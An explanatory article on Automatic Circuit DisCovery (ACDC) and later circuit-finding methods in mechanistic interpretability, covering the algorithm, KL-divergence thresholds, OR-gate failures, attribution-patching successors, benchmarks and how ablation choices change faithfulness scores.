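# Automated circuit discovery (ACDC) and the debate over automating mechanistic interpretability

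## How ACDC finds a circuit

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC) is an algorithm that searches a trained language model for the small set of internal connections that carries out one particular behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) presented it at the NeurIPS conference in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse-engineer the algorithms that a trained neural network carries out internally. It is needed because people design the training procedure but don't decide what the network learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Before ACDC, researchers had to trace the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour by hand, one experiment after another, and ACDC automates the most repetitive part of that work.

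### The network as a graph

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. A standard formula turns these scores into probabilities. The model computes the scores through a stack of layers, which contain attention heads that move information between token positions and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) that process the information at each position separately. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model that circuit researchers favor because it is small, has twelve layers, each with twelve heads and one MLP.

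All these parts pass information through a shared running total, the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how each layer reads from the stream and adds its result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token embedding and everything earlier layers have written. A head in layer 2 can therefore feed a head in layer 9 directly, without anything in layers 3 to 8 relaying its output.

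Researchers can draw the model as a computational graph. The nodes are the attention heads, the MLP layers, the input and the output, and each edge carries one node's output to one later node. Because a node's input is a sum of earlier outputs, an experimenter can alter a single edge by replacing one node's contribution to a later node's input, without changing what the first node sends to any other node. A circuit is a subgraph said to carry out one behaviour.

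The basic experiment on such a graph is activation patching. It uses a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a similar corrupted prompt, which lacks the information needed to produce it. For "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 Small completes with a number above 17, a suitable corrupted prompt changes 1517 to 1501. The experimenter runs the model on the corrupted prompt and stores its internal values, then runs it on the clean prompt while overwriting one value with the stored one, and measures how much the output changes. A large change means the overwritten value mattered.

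Activation patching finds components that matter to the difference between the two prompts. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" patched with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This experiment will find components that deal with the person, but it will miss any that make the answer a country, since both prompts call for one.

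Patching with a corrupted value is one form of ablation, which is any replacement meant to remove a component's contribution. Some researchers substitute zero or an average instead, and there has been dispute over which to use. Ablation can also test a finished circuit. Researchers ablate everything outside it and measure its faithfulness, which is how closely what remains reproduces the full model's behaviour.

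### Two circuits found by hand

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) studied sentences that give a start year and an unfinished end year for something such as a war or dynasty. Its metric was the probability GPT-2 Small assigns to valid end years minus the probability it assigns to invalid ones. This difference averaged 81.7% over 10,000 sentences. In the corrupted prompts, the last two digits of the start year were replaced with 01.

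They worked backwards from the output. First they patched the direct route from each of the 144 heads and 12 MLPs to the logits, one at a time. This variant, path patching, keeps the change from spreading to everything downstream. The MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one head in layer 9 stood out. But an MLP works on one position at a time and has no access to the start year several tokens back, so some other component had to bring the year forward. The researchers therefore patched the routes that run through those MLPs and found a handful of heads in layers 5 to 9. To check the result, they fed corrupted input to the whole model except along the circuit's paths. The probability difference was still 72.7%, about 89% of the original. When they corrupted only the circuit instead, it dropped to −36.6%.

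After finding the circuit, they ran other experiments to explain it. These suggested that the heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence and that the MLPs, most clearly those in layers 9 and 10, then raise the probability of larger numbers.

Wang, Variengien, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, had already done something similar for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". Their corrupted prompts used three unrelated names, so that no name was the obvious answer. Their metric was the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. They first patched direct routes to the output and found three "name mover" heads that copy a name into the answer, and two "negative" heads that push against the right answer. They then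 looked for what steers the name movers, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 that divert the name movers' attention from the repeated name. A further round led them to heads that detect the repetition.

The final circuit had 26 heads in seven classes and kept 87% of the full model's logit difference. Earlier, Wang and colleagues had knocked out all the name movers at once to see whether they had missed any. The logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named backup name movers, compensated.

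### The step that ACDC automates

Conmy and colleagues saw the same routine in these two studies and in several others, and set it out as a workflow:

1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that brings it out, and a metric for how well the model performs.
2. Choose how finely to divide the model. The nodes might be whole heads and MLPs, or single neurons, or each head might split into its queries and keys (which settle where it looks) and its values (which settle what it copies). One can also give each token position its own node.
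3. Patch again and again, usually from the output backwards, and discard every component and connection that the behaviour can do without.

ACDC automates only step 3. A person still makes the first two choices and, once the search ends, has to work out what each surviving part does. *Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Atkinson and Prakash, 2024), a set of teaching notes, covers the same three steps. In the notes, Atkinson attributes ACDC's fame more to this framing than to the algorithm.

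The manual choices limit what any search can find. In one test case, a small model that completes Python documentation, one head does a different job at each of two token positions. ACDC could not separate the two jobs because Conmy and colleagues had not given positions their own nodes, which would have made the search much slower on such long prompts. For some tiny transformers compiled from known programs, they had to scramble the position information in the corrupted prompts as well as the tokens. Otherwise ACDC recovered none of the components that depend only on position, for the same reason that the Merkel and Biden prompts hide the country.

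### The algorithm, line by line

ACDC takes four inputs: the computational graph *G*, a set of clean prompts, a matching set of corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ > 0. Before the search starts, it runs the full model once on the corrupted prompts and stores every activation. To cut an edge during the search, it replaces the edge's value with the stored corrupted value.

The search keeps a current subgraph *H*. To evaluate *H*, the program runs the model on the clean prompts with every edge outside *H* cut, and compares the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the full model. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the full model gives token *t* the probability P(t) and the subgraph gives it Q(t), then

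D_KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log [P(t) / Q(t)],

summed over all tokens. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. D_KL(G‖H) stands for its average over the prompts.

The procedure then goes as follows.

- **Line 1** sets *H* equal to *G*. Nothing is missing yet, so the divergence is zero.
- **Line 2** sorts the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the nodes that feed it.
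- **Lines 3 and 4** are two nested loops. The outer one visits each node *v* in that order, and the inner one visits each node *w* that has an edge into *v*.
- **Line 5** makes a trial graph, *H*_new, which is *H* without the edge from *w* to *v*.
- **Line 6** applies the test: D_KL(G‖H_new) − D_KL(G‖H) < τ.
- **Line 7** makes the cut permanent if the test holds, by replacing *H* with *H*_new. If it does not hold, the edge stays and the loop moves on.

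When the loops have covered every edge, the program returns *H*.

Because of the second term in line 6, the test measures how much worse the trial graph is than the *current* graph, which already includes all earlier cuts, not how much worse it is than the full model. Both terms still compare *H* with *G*, but their difference isolates the newest cut. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026), which still includes ACDC among its methods three years on, states the rule the same way. If removing an edge brings the output closer to the full model's, the left-hand side is negative, so ACDC always removes that edge.

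The search is greedy, meaning it never reverses a cut, so the result can depend on the order in which the inner loop visits the senders. By default ACDC goes from later layers to earlier ones and from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, but on one task, in which a two-layer model continues a repeated sequence, Conmy and colleagues got better results by visiting lower-numbered heads first. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists this dependence on order as something later methods avoid. How much it harms the result will vary. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) tried a related search, which sweeps back and forth through the layers of a transformer trained to fit formulas to data, and found that early cuts often trapped the search in a needlessly large circuit. The paper was comparing that search with its own rival method, on a different kind of model, but ACDC shares the mechanism.

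ACDC grew out of Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, which tests a hypothesis about a network by resampling the activations that should not affect the behaviour if the hypothesis is right. ACDC in effect tests a long series of simple hypotheses of this type, each about whether one edge matters.

### Why KL divergence

Logit difference, which Wang and colleagues used for the IOI task, is a problematic metric for ACDC because a circuit can score higher than the full model. Removing the two negative heads, which work against the correct name, raises the logit difference. A search that accepts any cut that improves the score will therefore remove these heads, even though the full model uses them. Conmy and colleagues saw recovered IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with about 4 for the full model, so those circuits don't reflect how GPT-2 Small behaves.

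Searching for a subgraph that matches the model's logit difference, rather than one that maximises it, proved unstable. In one run of an early version, the subgraph's logit difference ranged from 1.5, below the target, to 5.0, above it. Cutting a useful head looks like an improvement when the subgraph is above the target and a loss when it is below, so whether the head survives depends on when the search reaches it. A third rule, which keeps an edge only if cutting it changes the score by a large amount in either direction, did even worse on IOI.

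KL divergence avoids the overshoot because it rises with any departure from the full model's distribution. It also doesn't require labelled right and wrong answers, so it works for any next-token prediction. Conmy and colleagues called it the least flawed metric they had tried, but even with it, ACDC found the negative IOI heads only at very small thresholds.

A drawback of KL divergence is that it measures changes across the whole vocabulary, including those unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda make this point and say they personally trust logit difference the most when metrics disagree. Heimersheim also co-wrote the ACDC paper. Their preference can be reconciled with ACDC's use of KL divergence, because a person who inspects patches one by one can notice when a score has gone up for a bad reason, and ACDC's loop has no such check.

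### What the threshold does not limit, and what the search costs

The threshold limits how much each cut can raise the KL divergence, but not the total increase. Suppose a graph has 1,000 edges, τ is 0.01, and cutting each of 950 edges raises the divergence by 0.002. Every one of those cuts passes the test, but together they raise the divergence by 950 × 0.002 = 1.9. If the full model was practically certain of its answer, a divergence of 1.9 means that the circuit gives that answer a probability of about 15%.

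In real runs, the final KL divergence can be far above the threshold τ. On the Python documentation task, Conmy and colleagues report that a run with τ = 0.005 kept 258 of 1,377 edges and ended with a divergence of 0.33, or 66 times the threshold. With τ = 0.095, the search kept only 34 edges and the divergence was 1.2. So τ mainly controls the size of the circuit and is a poor guide to how faithful it will be. Users have to try several values and measure faithfulness afterwards.

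Each trial cut takes one patched forward pass over the prompts, so a full search needs about as many passes as the graph has edges. GPT-2 Small has 32,923 edges when queries, keys and values are treated separately. A head in layer *l*, counting from zero, can read from the embedding and from 13 components in each earlier layer, which makes 1 + 13*l* senders. It reads from each sender three times, for query, key and value, so the 144 heads receive 31,320 edges in total. The MLPs receive another 1,014 and the output 157, and three internal links per head account for the remaining 432.

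Conmy and colleagues mention an IOI run that took 8 minutes on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. That run used 50 prompts and a coarser graph without the three-way split, which has roughly 11,600 edges by the same count. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours. GPT-2 Small is also a tiny model. *SafeSeek* (2026) notes that the compute ACDC needs grows linearly with the number of edges, which often confines it to smaller models. Edges multiply faster than components because nearly every component can feed every later one, so a model with twice as many layers has about four times as many edges. Each pass through the bigger model also takes more compute.

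### The OR gate

Some failures would remain even if computing time were free. Conmy and colleagues built a one-layer transformer in which two heads send the values *x* and *y* to an MLP that computes

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y),

where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. With inputs of 0 or 1 this is an OR gate: the output is 1 if either input is 1. In the experiment both heads output 1, and cutting an edge sets its value to zero.

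Both inputs start at 1, so 1 − x − y is −1, the ReLU gives 0 and the output is 1. ACDC first cuts *x*, setting it to 0. Now 1 − 0 − 1 is 0, so the ReLU still gives 0 and the output is still 1. Because the output hasn't changed, the cut passes at any threshold, and ACDC never restores *x*. Next it tries cutting *y*. With both inputs at 0, the ReLU gives 1 and the output falls to 0, so ACDC keeps *y*. If it had tried *y* first, it would have kept *x* instead. Either way, the circuit reproduces the output exactly but leaves out half of the mechanism.

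A method that relies on gradients, the rates at which the output responds to tiny changes in each input, does worse here. At the starting point, the quantity inside the ReLU is −1, well within the flat part of the function. A small change to *x* or *y* does not change the output, so both gradients are zero and the method discards both inputs. Conmy and colleagues confirmed this with a gradient-based pruning method they had adapted for comparison.

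The backup name movers in the IOI circuit behave much like this toy example, and Heimersheim and Nanda recommend thinking of them as OR gates. Unlike the toy's backup, though, real backups compensate only partly. Heimersheim and Nanda cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which the backups made up for about 70% of the lost effect, leaving 30% for a patching experiment to detect. Whether ACDC keeps such a head depends on whether the remaining effect exceeds τ.

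Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, trace the blind spot to the direction of the patching. ACDC puts corrupted values into a clean run. This works well for an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, because corrupting any one of them changes the output. For an OR gate, ACDC finds only some of the inputs, and a gradient estimate finds none. Patching clean values into a corrupted run reverses the problem. Each input to an OR gate then shows its effect, because one clean input is enough to switch the gate on, but no single input can restore an AND gate. Chen and colleagues therefore run the search in both directions and compare the two circuits. Edges that appear only under ACDC's patching belong to AND gates, and edges that appear only under the reverse patching belong to OR gates. Conmy and colleagues had already noted that the toy problem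 has many easy fixes, but they did not pursue them because it was less clear which of them would help with real language models.

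## How well ACDC recovers known circuits, and the faster methods that followed

Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on behaviours whose circuits people had already traced by hand, treating those circuits as the correct answers. The behaviours included IOI and Greater-Than in GPT-2 Small, and Docstring, in which a four-layer model with attention heads but no MLPs completes Python documentation.

At a given threshold, a search has a true-positive rate, the share of the known circuit's edges that it keeps, and a false-positive rate, the share of the model's other edges that it keeps. Plotting the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate for many thresholds gives the ROC curve. The area under this curve (AUC) measures how well the method ranks the circuit's edges above the rest. An AUC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is chance.

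Conmy and colleagues adapted two older pruning methods to compare with ACDC. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask over heads and MLPs, with a penalty for keeping too many of them. Head Importance Score for Pruning (HISP) gives each component a gradient-based score and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The table shows each method's AUC when the goal is a low KL divergence between the full model's predictions and the circuit's. The last column shows ACDC's AUC with the metric from the original hand study, which was probability difference for Greater-Than and logit difference for the other two.

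| Task | ACDC (KL) | Subnetwork Probing (KL) | HISP (KL) | ACDC (task metric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 | 0.589 |
| Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 | 0.461 |
| Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 | 0.972 |

With KL divergence, ACDC came first on all three tasks. Scoring by edges somewhat favours ACDC because the other two methods choose whole components, but it also led when Conmy and colleagues scored by components. ACDC lost this lead under other settings. With logit difference on IOI, HISP reached an AUC of 0.836, far above ACDC's. When Conmy and colleagues kept KL divergence but replaced activations with zeros instead of corrupted values, ACDC's AUC on IOI fell to 0.539, barely above chance. They concluded that ACDC was not robust.

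### What the recovered circuits contained

ACDC's best-known result is for Greater-Than. It kept 68 of GPT-2 Small's roughly 32,000 edges. All 68 were in the circuit that people had found by hand, and they covered all five of its component types. But the hand-found circuit has 262 edges, so ACDC missed about three quarters of them. This run also used probability difference as its metric, and with that metric ACDC's AUC over all thresholds was only 0.461. The clean result came from one good threshold, and a researcher studying a new behaviour would have no known circuit to use in finding that threshold.

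On IOI, a run with τ = 0.0575 found nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had identified. Conmy and colleagues judged these nine sufficient to do the task. One part of the appendix counts previous-token heads (which carry information forward from the preceding token) among the nine and another lists them as missing, so it is unclear exactly which classes the nine belong to. The negative name movers were certainly missing. They appeared only when the threshold was lowered to about 0.004, in a circuit of 443 edges that also contained several heads the hand study had not documented. AUC counts such heads as mistakes, although some may be parts of the circuit that people overlooked.

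Docstring has the highest AUC, but matching the manual circuit did not mean doing the task well. The manual circuit has 37 edges, and ACDC found a very similar one with 34. The full model's mean logit difference between the right variable name and the wrong ones is 0.48. It is −1.7 for ACDC's circuit and −1.6 for the manual one, so on average both give a wrong name a higher logit than the right one. A lower threshold gave a 258-edge circuit with a logit difference of 0.58, close to the full model's, yet at least 221 of its edges count as false positives.

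Conmy and colleagues also checked whether the methods find circuits that don't exist. They took the two-layer model that continues repeated sequences and shuffled its weights within each layer, which destroyed the ability but largely preserved general properties of the activations, such as their average size. They then used each method to search this "reset network" for a subgraph that reproduced the original model's output, which a sound method should fail to find. All the methods came much closer to the original output when they searched the trained network. But HISP and Subnetwork Probing also made progress toward matching that output on the reset network when they used zero activations, as did Subnetwork Probing to some extent with corrupted ones. ACDC was less prone to this.

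Mathwin and colleagues made an early attempt to use ACDC on a behaviour whose circuit was not already known. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes "So Dave is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". Conmy and colleagues report that the search highlighted an unexpected node, the MLP in layer 7 at the word "is", which had more incoming connections than any other node. Attention patterns in ordinary runs of the model were consistent with the pathway ACDC found.

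### Scoring every edge at once

ACDC needs a separate forward pass for each edge. Within months, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaced those passes with an estimate based on attribution patching, which Neel Nanda had proposed earlier that year.

Let L(e) be the metric as a function of the value e that one edge carries during the clean run. Activation patching measures L(e_corr) − L(e_clean), the change when the edge's clean value gives way to its corrupted one. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean value gives

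L(e_corr) ≈ L(e_clean) + (e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e,

with the derivative taken at e_clean. The estimated effect of patching the edge is therefore

(e_corr − e_clean)ᵀ ∂L/∂e.

The formula multiplies how far the edge's value would move by how steeply the metric responds to a small move. One forward pass on the corrupted prompt gives e_corr, one on the clean prompt gives e_clean, and one backward pass gives the derivatives. A single backward pass is enough for tens of thousands of edges because a node's input is the sum of the edges entering it. A small change to any of those edges changes the sum by the same amount, so they all share one gradient.

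Edge Attribution Patching (EAP) averages this score over the prompts, takes its absolute value and keeps the *k* highest-scoring edges. Its average AUC over IOI, Docstring and Greater-Than was higher than ACDC's. EAP had the best AUC on two of the three tasks, and ACDC with KL divergence had the best on the third. EAP needs three passes, far fewer than ACDC, but Syed and colleagues overstated the difference when they wrote that the number of forward passes ACDC needs grows exponentially with the number of nodes. ACDC tests each edge once, and *n* nodes can have at most n(n − 1)/2 edges between them, so the number grows at most quadratically.

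EAP cannot use KL divergence, the metric that suited ACDC best. In the clean run, the model's output is identical to the output it is compared with, so the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Every edge would therefore score zero, so Syed and colleagues used the task metrics instead.

EAP's estimates of patching effects were poor. On Docstring, Syed and colleagues found that the estimates correlated only weakly with the true effects (R² = 0.27). From the fitted line, they concluded that EAP made effects look about twice as large as they were. The outliers they examined were edges from the token and position embeddings. For these edges, the metric changes nonlinearly as the value moves from clean to corrupted, so a linear estimate from the clean end is too large.

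EAP approximates patching badly, yet it beats ACDC, which really patches. This is probably partly because AUC depends only on the order of the edges, so the sizes of the scores can be badly wrong without lowering the AUC. EAP's use of absolute values must also help, since it gives the negative name movers high scores, whereas ACDC run on logit difference discards them. Syed and colleagues still recommended using ACDC after EAP, on the smaller graph that EAP selects. This combination gave better results on Docstring than EAP alone.

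### Averaging the gradient along a path

A gradient at the clean input says little about an edge if the metric happens to be flat there. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, dealt with this by borrowing integrated gradients, a technique for working out which input words matter to a prediction. Their method, EAP-IG, blends the embeddings of the corrupted and clean prompts in several proportions, runs the model on each blend and averages the gradients. For an edge from node *u* to node *v*, the score is

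(z′_u − z_u)ᵀ · (1/K) Σ ∂L_k/∂v, summed over k = 1, …, K.

Here z_u and z′_u are the outputs of *u* on the clean and corrupted prompts, L_k is the loss on a blend that is k/K clean, and the derivative is with respect to the input of *v*. Hanna and colleagues found five steps sufficient, so EAP-IG takes roughly five times as much compute as EAP, which is still very little. In the OR gate where a plain gradient is zero, if both inputs rise together from 0 to 1, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so each input gets a score of magnitude 0.5. The averaging also makes KL divergence usable, because the model's output on a blended prompt differs from its output on the clean one, so the slope is no longer zero.

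Hanna and colleagues also changed the test. Instead of comparing circuits with a key, they measured faithfulness, on a scale that allows comparison between tasks:

faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′),

where *b* is the full model's score on the clean prompts, *b′* its score on the corrupted prompts, and *m* the circuit's score when everything outside it carries corrupted values. If the full model's logit difference is 4 on clean prompts and 0 on corrupted ones, a circuit that reaches 3.4 has a faithfulness of 0.85. A value above 1 means that the circuit outdoes the model.

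On six tasks in GPT-2 Small, EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's, and more faithful on many of them. Scores from exact patching sometimes gave better circuits than either method. EAP-IG is still used on newer models. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, applied it to prompts such as "The bridge was inspected by the", where the next word should be a living agent. Reaching 85% faithfulness took 1.74% of the edges in Qwen 3 4B, but 7% to 13% in GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. Those larger circuits are a lot for a person to interpret, since a model has many thousands of edges.

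### Learning which edges to keep

Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, optimises all the edges together, whereas EAP and EAP-IG score each edge separately. Every edge gets a mask value between 0 (fully ablated) and 1 (fully kept), and gradient descent adjusts these values to keep the masked model's output close to the original while removing a set fraction of the edges. The method can run on many GPUs in parallel, and Bhaskar and colleagues scaled it to CodeLlama-13B, a model about a hundred times the size of GPT-2 Small. It uses more compute and memory than EAP. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) found that Edge Pruning took 2,921 seconds on IOI in GPT-2 Small with one NVIDIA H100, compared with 4 seconds for EAP.

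Gu and colleagues' method first runs EAP with a lenient cutoff to discard the edges that clearly don't matter, then starts Edge Pruning from the edges that remain. This took 1,579 seconds, 46% less time than Edge Pruning alone. At the same circuit size, about 6% of the edges, the logit difference was 3.42, compared with 3.48 for Edge Pruning and 3.13 for EAP. The hybrid also kept the four heads that steer the name movers away from the repeated name. EAP alone lost some of these heads at this size, because they work jointly with other heads and score low individually. Gu and colleagues tested the hybrid only on this task in this model, and they had not tuned the cutoff.

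### A common benchmark

By 2025 there were many such methods, and most papers had tested their own on different tasks with different metrics. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, set up a shared comparison. Its circuit track covers IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, in four models from GPT-2 Small up to Llama 3.1 8B. The benchmark uses the faithfulness ratio above, with logit difference as the score, and measures it at ten circuit sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges. This gives a curve, which the benchmark summarises in two ways:

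- CPR (circuit performance ratio) is the area under the curve. Higher is better, so it rewards circuits that do the task well.
- CMD (circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and the line at 1. Lower is better, so it rewards circuits that behave like the full model.

EAP-IG did best on average on both. On IOI in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, for example, its CMD was 0.02, compared with 0.15 for EAP and 0.72 for random edges. Exact patching of one edge at a time scored 0.49 in the same test, although it had been among the best on GPT-2 Small. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it scored poorly because it was so slow that they gave it fewer examples, and because measuring edges one by one does not reliably predict what happens when many are removed at once. They could run it only on the two smallest models. ACDC, which needs about as much compute, is not in their results table.

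A shared task later that year added eight methods from three teams. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report that an ensemble by Mondorf and colleagues had the highest CPR scores. It averages three variants of EAP with a version of Edge Pruning that starts from EAP-IG's scores. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, it raised CPR from EAP-IG's 1.85 to 2.43. The team entered it only for the two smallest models. Nikankin and colleagues, who resampled the training prompts and dropped edges whose score kept switching between positive and negative, had especially strong CMD scores. CMD often had little room to improve, with scores moving from 0.03 to 0.02.

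In September 2026, *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reported an average CPR of 5.6 on the benchmark's private test set, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method also learns a mask, but each training step picks a circuit size at random. A single run therefore produces one ranking of the edges that works for every size, with smaller circuits nested inside larger ones.

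A circuit that matched the full model at every size would have a CPR of about 1. An average of 5.6 is possible only if many of the circuits produce a much larger logit difference in favor of the right answer than the model does. Conmy and colleagues stopped using logit difference for ACDC because of this overshoot. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in CPR and propose a second measure, based on how often small circuits still rank the right answer above the wrong one. On that measure, their method was either the best or close behind integrated gradients, so its advantage was much smaller than the average CPR suggests.

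### Components that back each other up

Scoring components one at a time gives misleading scores when one component can stand in for another. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, October 2026) shows this with the name movers in GPT-2 Small. When the researchers patched each group on its own, the main name movers scored only 0.14, because their backups compensated, while the backups scored 0.74. When they held components further downstream at their clean values to prevent this compensation, the main name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

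Their search method, JuntaLearner, patches whole sets of heads. It draws sets at random, measures how much performance drops when each set is removed, and makes the heads in sets that caused large drops more likely to appear in later draws. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only in combination, and then shrink so that the method can tell individual heads apart.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared methods on five tasks in three models. One measure was the share of performance lost when the circuit was removed, weighted towards small circuits. On this measure, JuntaLearner scored 0.65 with one setting per model, the best variant of EAP 0.56, Matryoshka Attribution 0.55 and the best variant of EAP-IG 0.51. JuntaLearner's lead was mostly over these approximations, since exact patching of one head at a time scored 0.64. It had a clearer advantage in speed on large models. On Llama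 3.1 8B, it took about 15 minutes on the slowest task, compared with 97 for exact patching. It was slower than exact patching on the two smaller models.

Training on shrinking sets improved the results on all three models. Holding all the downstream components fixed, the step that put the name movers in the right order, lowered every score on GPT-2 Small and Llama. On Qwen3 1.7B, it made the circuits more specific to their task but worse on the other two measures. The main experiments cover only attention heads.

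How JuntaLearner compares with Matryoshka Attribution on the MIB tasks, this time with whole components as the units, depends heavily on the metric. Vaidyanathan and colleagues attribute most of Matryoshka's lead on CPR to overshoot. Their published totals work out to an average CMD of about 0.92 for Matryoshka and 0.24 for JuntaLearner, where zero is best. Random rankings of edges scored around 0.7 in the original benchmark, so by this measure the leaderboard's top method poorly reflects the model's own behaviour. When they capped faithfulness at 1 and gave small circuits more weight, Matryoshka came out ahead again. The choice of method therefore depends on whether a researcher wants a small circuit that can do the task or a faithful copy of the model's behaviour.

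### From heads to learned features

All these searches can also use nodes smaller than attention heads. A head may do several jobs, as in the Docstring model, and a circuit made of heads cannot separate them. *Sparse Feature Circuits*, by Marks and colleagues, and the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic therefore use learned features as nodes. Features often come from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Patching so many nodes one at a time is impractical, so both lines of work rely on gradient estimates. Arora and colleagues also ran their method on individual neurons and autoencoder features in Llama 3.1 8B. Whether such features are better units is still in doubt. In a separate track of MIB, which tests how well methods locate a specific concept inside a model, Mueller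 and colleagues found autoencoder features no better than the model's ordinary neurons.

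## Whether the circuits found are faithful and repeatable

Researchers judge a search method either by how faithful its circuits are or by how well those circuits match ones found by hand. Later studies found problems with both measures. They also found that a search on new prompts for the same task often returns different edges.

### How the ablation changes the score

To measure a circuit's faithfulness, researchers ablate the rest of the model, and they can do this in many ways. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices:

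- how finely to divide the model, for example into heads and MLPs or into neurons
- whether to ablate nodes, single edges or whole paths from input to output
- what to put in place of the original values: zeros, averages, noise, or values from a corrupted prompt (resample ablation)
- whether to treat token positions separately
- whether to put corrupted values into a clean run or clean values into a corrupted run
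- whether to ablate the circuit or everything outside it

They compared seven published studies, including those on IOI, Greater-Than and ACDC, and no two had made the same six choices.

The IOI circuit's faithfulness score depends heavily on the ablation method. Wang and colleagues kept the outputs of its 26 heads at the token positions where each has its role, and replaced all other head outputs with averages. The circuit then recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead of nodes, the score rose substantially. It fell when they used resample ablation instead of averages, and also when they treated all token positions alike. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100%, and others gave scores below 0%, which means that the circuit on its own favored the wrong name.

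Conmy and colleagues tested the circuit at the level of edges, using resample ablation and without separating token positions. The circuit's logit difference was 3.24, or 79% of the full model's 4.11. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%. Some of the gap may come from the prompts, since Wang and colleagues used fifteen sentence templates and Conmy and colleagues used one.

The faithfulness score also depends on whether researchers average over prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 1 on one prompt and 7 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 5. Wang and colleagues averaged first and then divided, which here gives 3.5 / 4, or 88%. Dividing first gives 200% and 71%, which average 136%. Dividing first also gave substantially higher scores on the real data.

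The scores behind these averages also vary widely between prompts. Across the middle half of the prompts, scores differed by up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. An average near 87% can therefore include prompts on which the circuit far outdoes the model and prompts on which it fails.

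The choice between nodes and edges can matter even more for circuits that ACDC finds. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested circuits for a copying task by keeping either only the edges that ACDC selected or every outgoing edge of any component with at least one selected edge. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher with the second method because it kept edges that are not in the circuit.

Some of these choices arguably have a right answer. Miller and colleagues agree that if researchers define a circuit by its edges and token positions, they should test it that way. For IOI, this test gives a median score well over 100%, so it does not support the original figure.

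The right replacement value, however, depends on the question. Zeros delete everything a component contributes, including any signal that the next word should be a name. Averages over similar sentences keep that signal, so they test only how the model chooses between names. Miller and colleagues also discuss a circuit that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When averages replace all the model's values, it is right about a third of the time, the same as chance. When the values come from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, it is never right, because they encode the wrong sport.

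### How the ablation changes the answer key

Because circuits found by hand may be incomplete, Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into the weights of a tiny transformer. One model reverses a list. The other outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". ACDC did badly with resample ablation, scoring an AUC of 0.20 on the first model and 0.68 on the second, but it scored a perfect 1.00 on both when it replaced activations with zeros.

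Miller and colleagues explain this with the second model, in which the second layer's attention head uses its edge from the input only to get token positions. These positions are the same in the clean and corrupted prompts, so resample ablation of the edge changes nothing and ACDC cuts it. Zero ablation removes the position information, which changes the output, so ACDC keeps the edge. Conmy and colleagues' answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation, so a reasonable cut counted as a mistake.

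Miller and colleagues then wrote keys that contained only the edges needed under resample ablation. ACDC, Subnetwork Probing and HISP all recovered these circuits perfectly. But Miller and colleagues had also adapted Subnetwork Probing and HISP to score edges instead of whole components, so the new keys were not the only change for those two methods.

They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. This is convincing for the Tracr models, because both keys are correct answers to different questions. The zero-ablation key lists what the program needs to run at all, and the resample key lists what it needs to respond differently to different inputs. The result is also encouraging for automated search, because all three methods found the right answer once the question was fixed.

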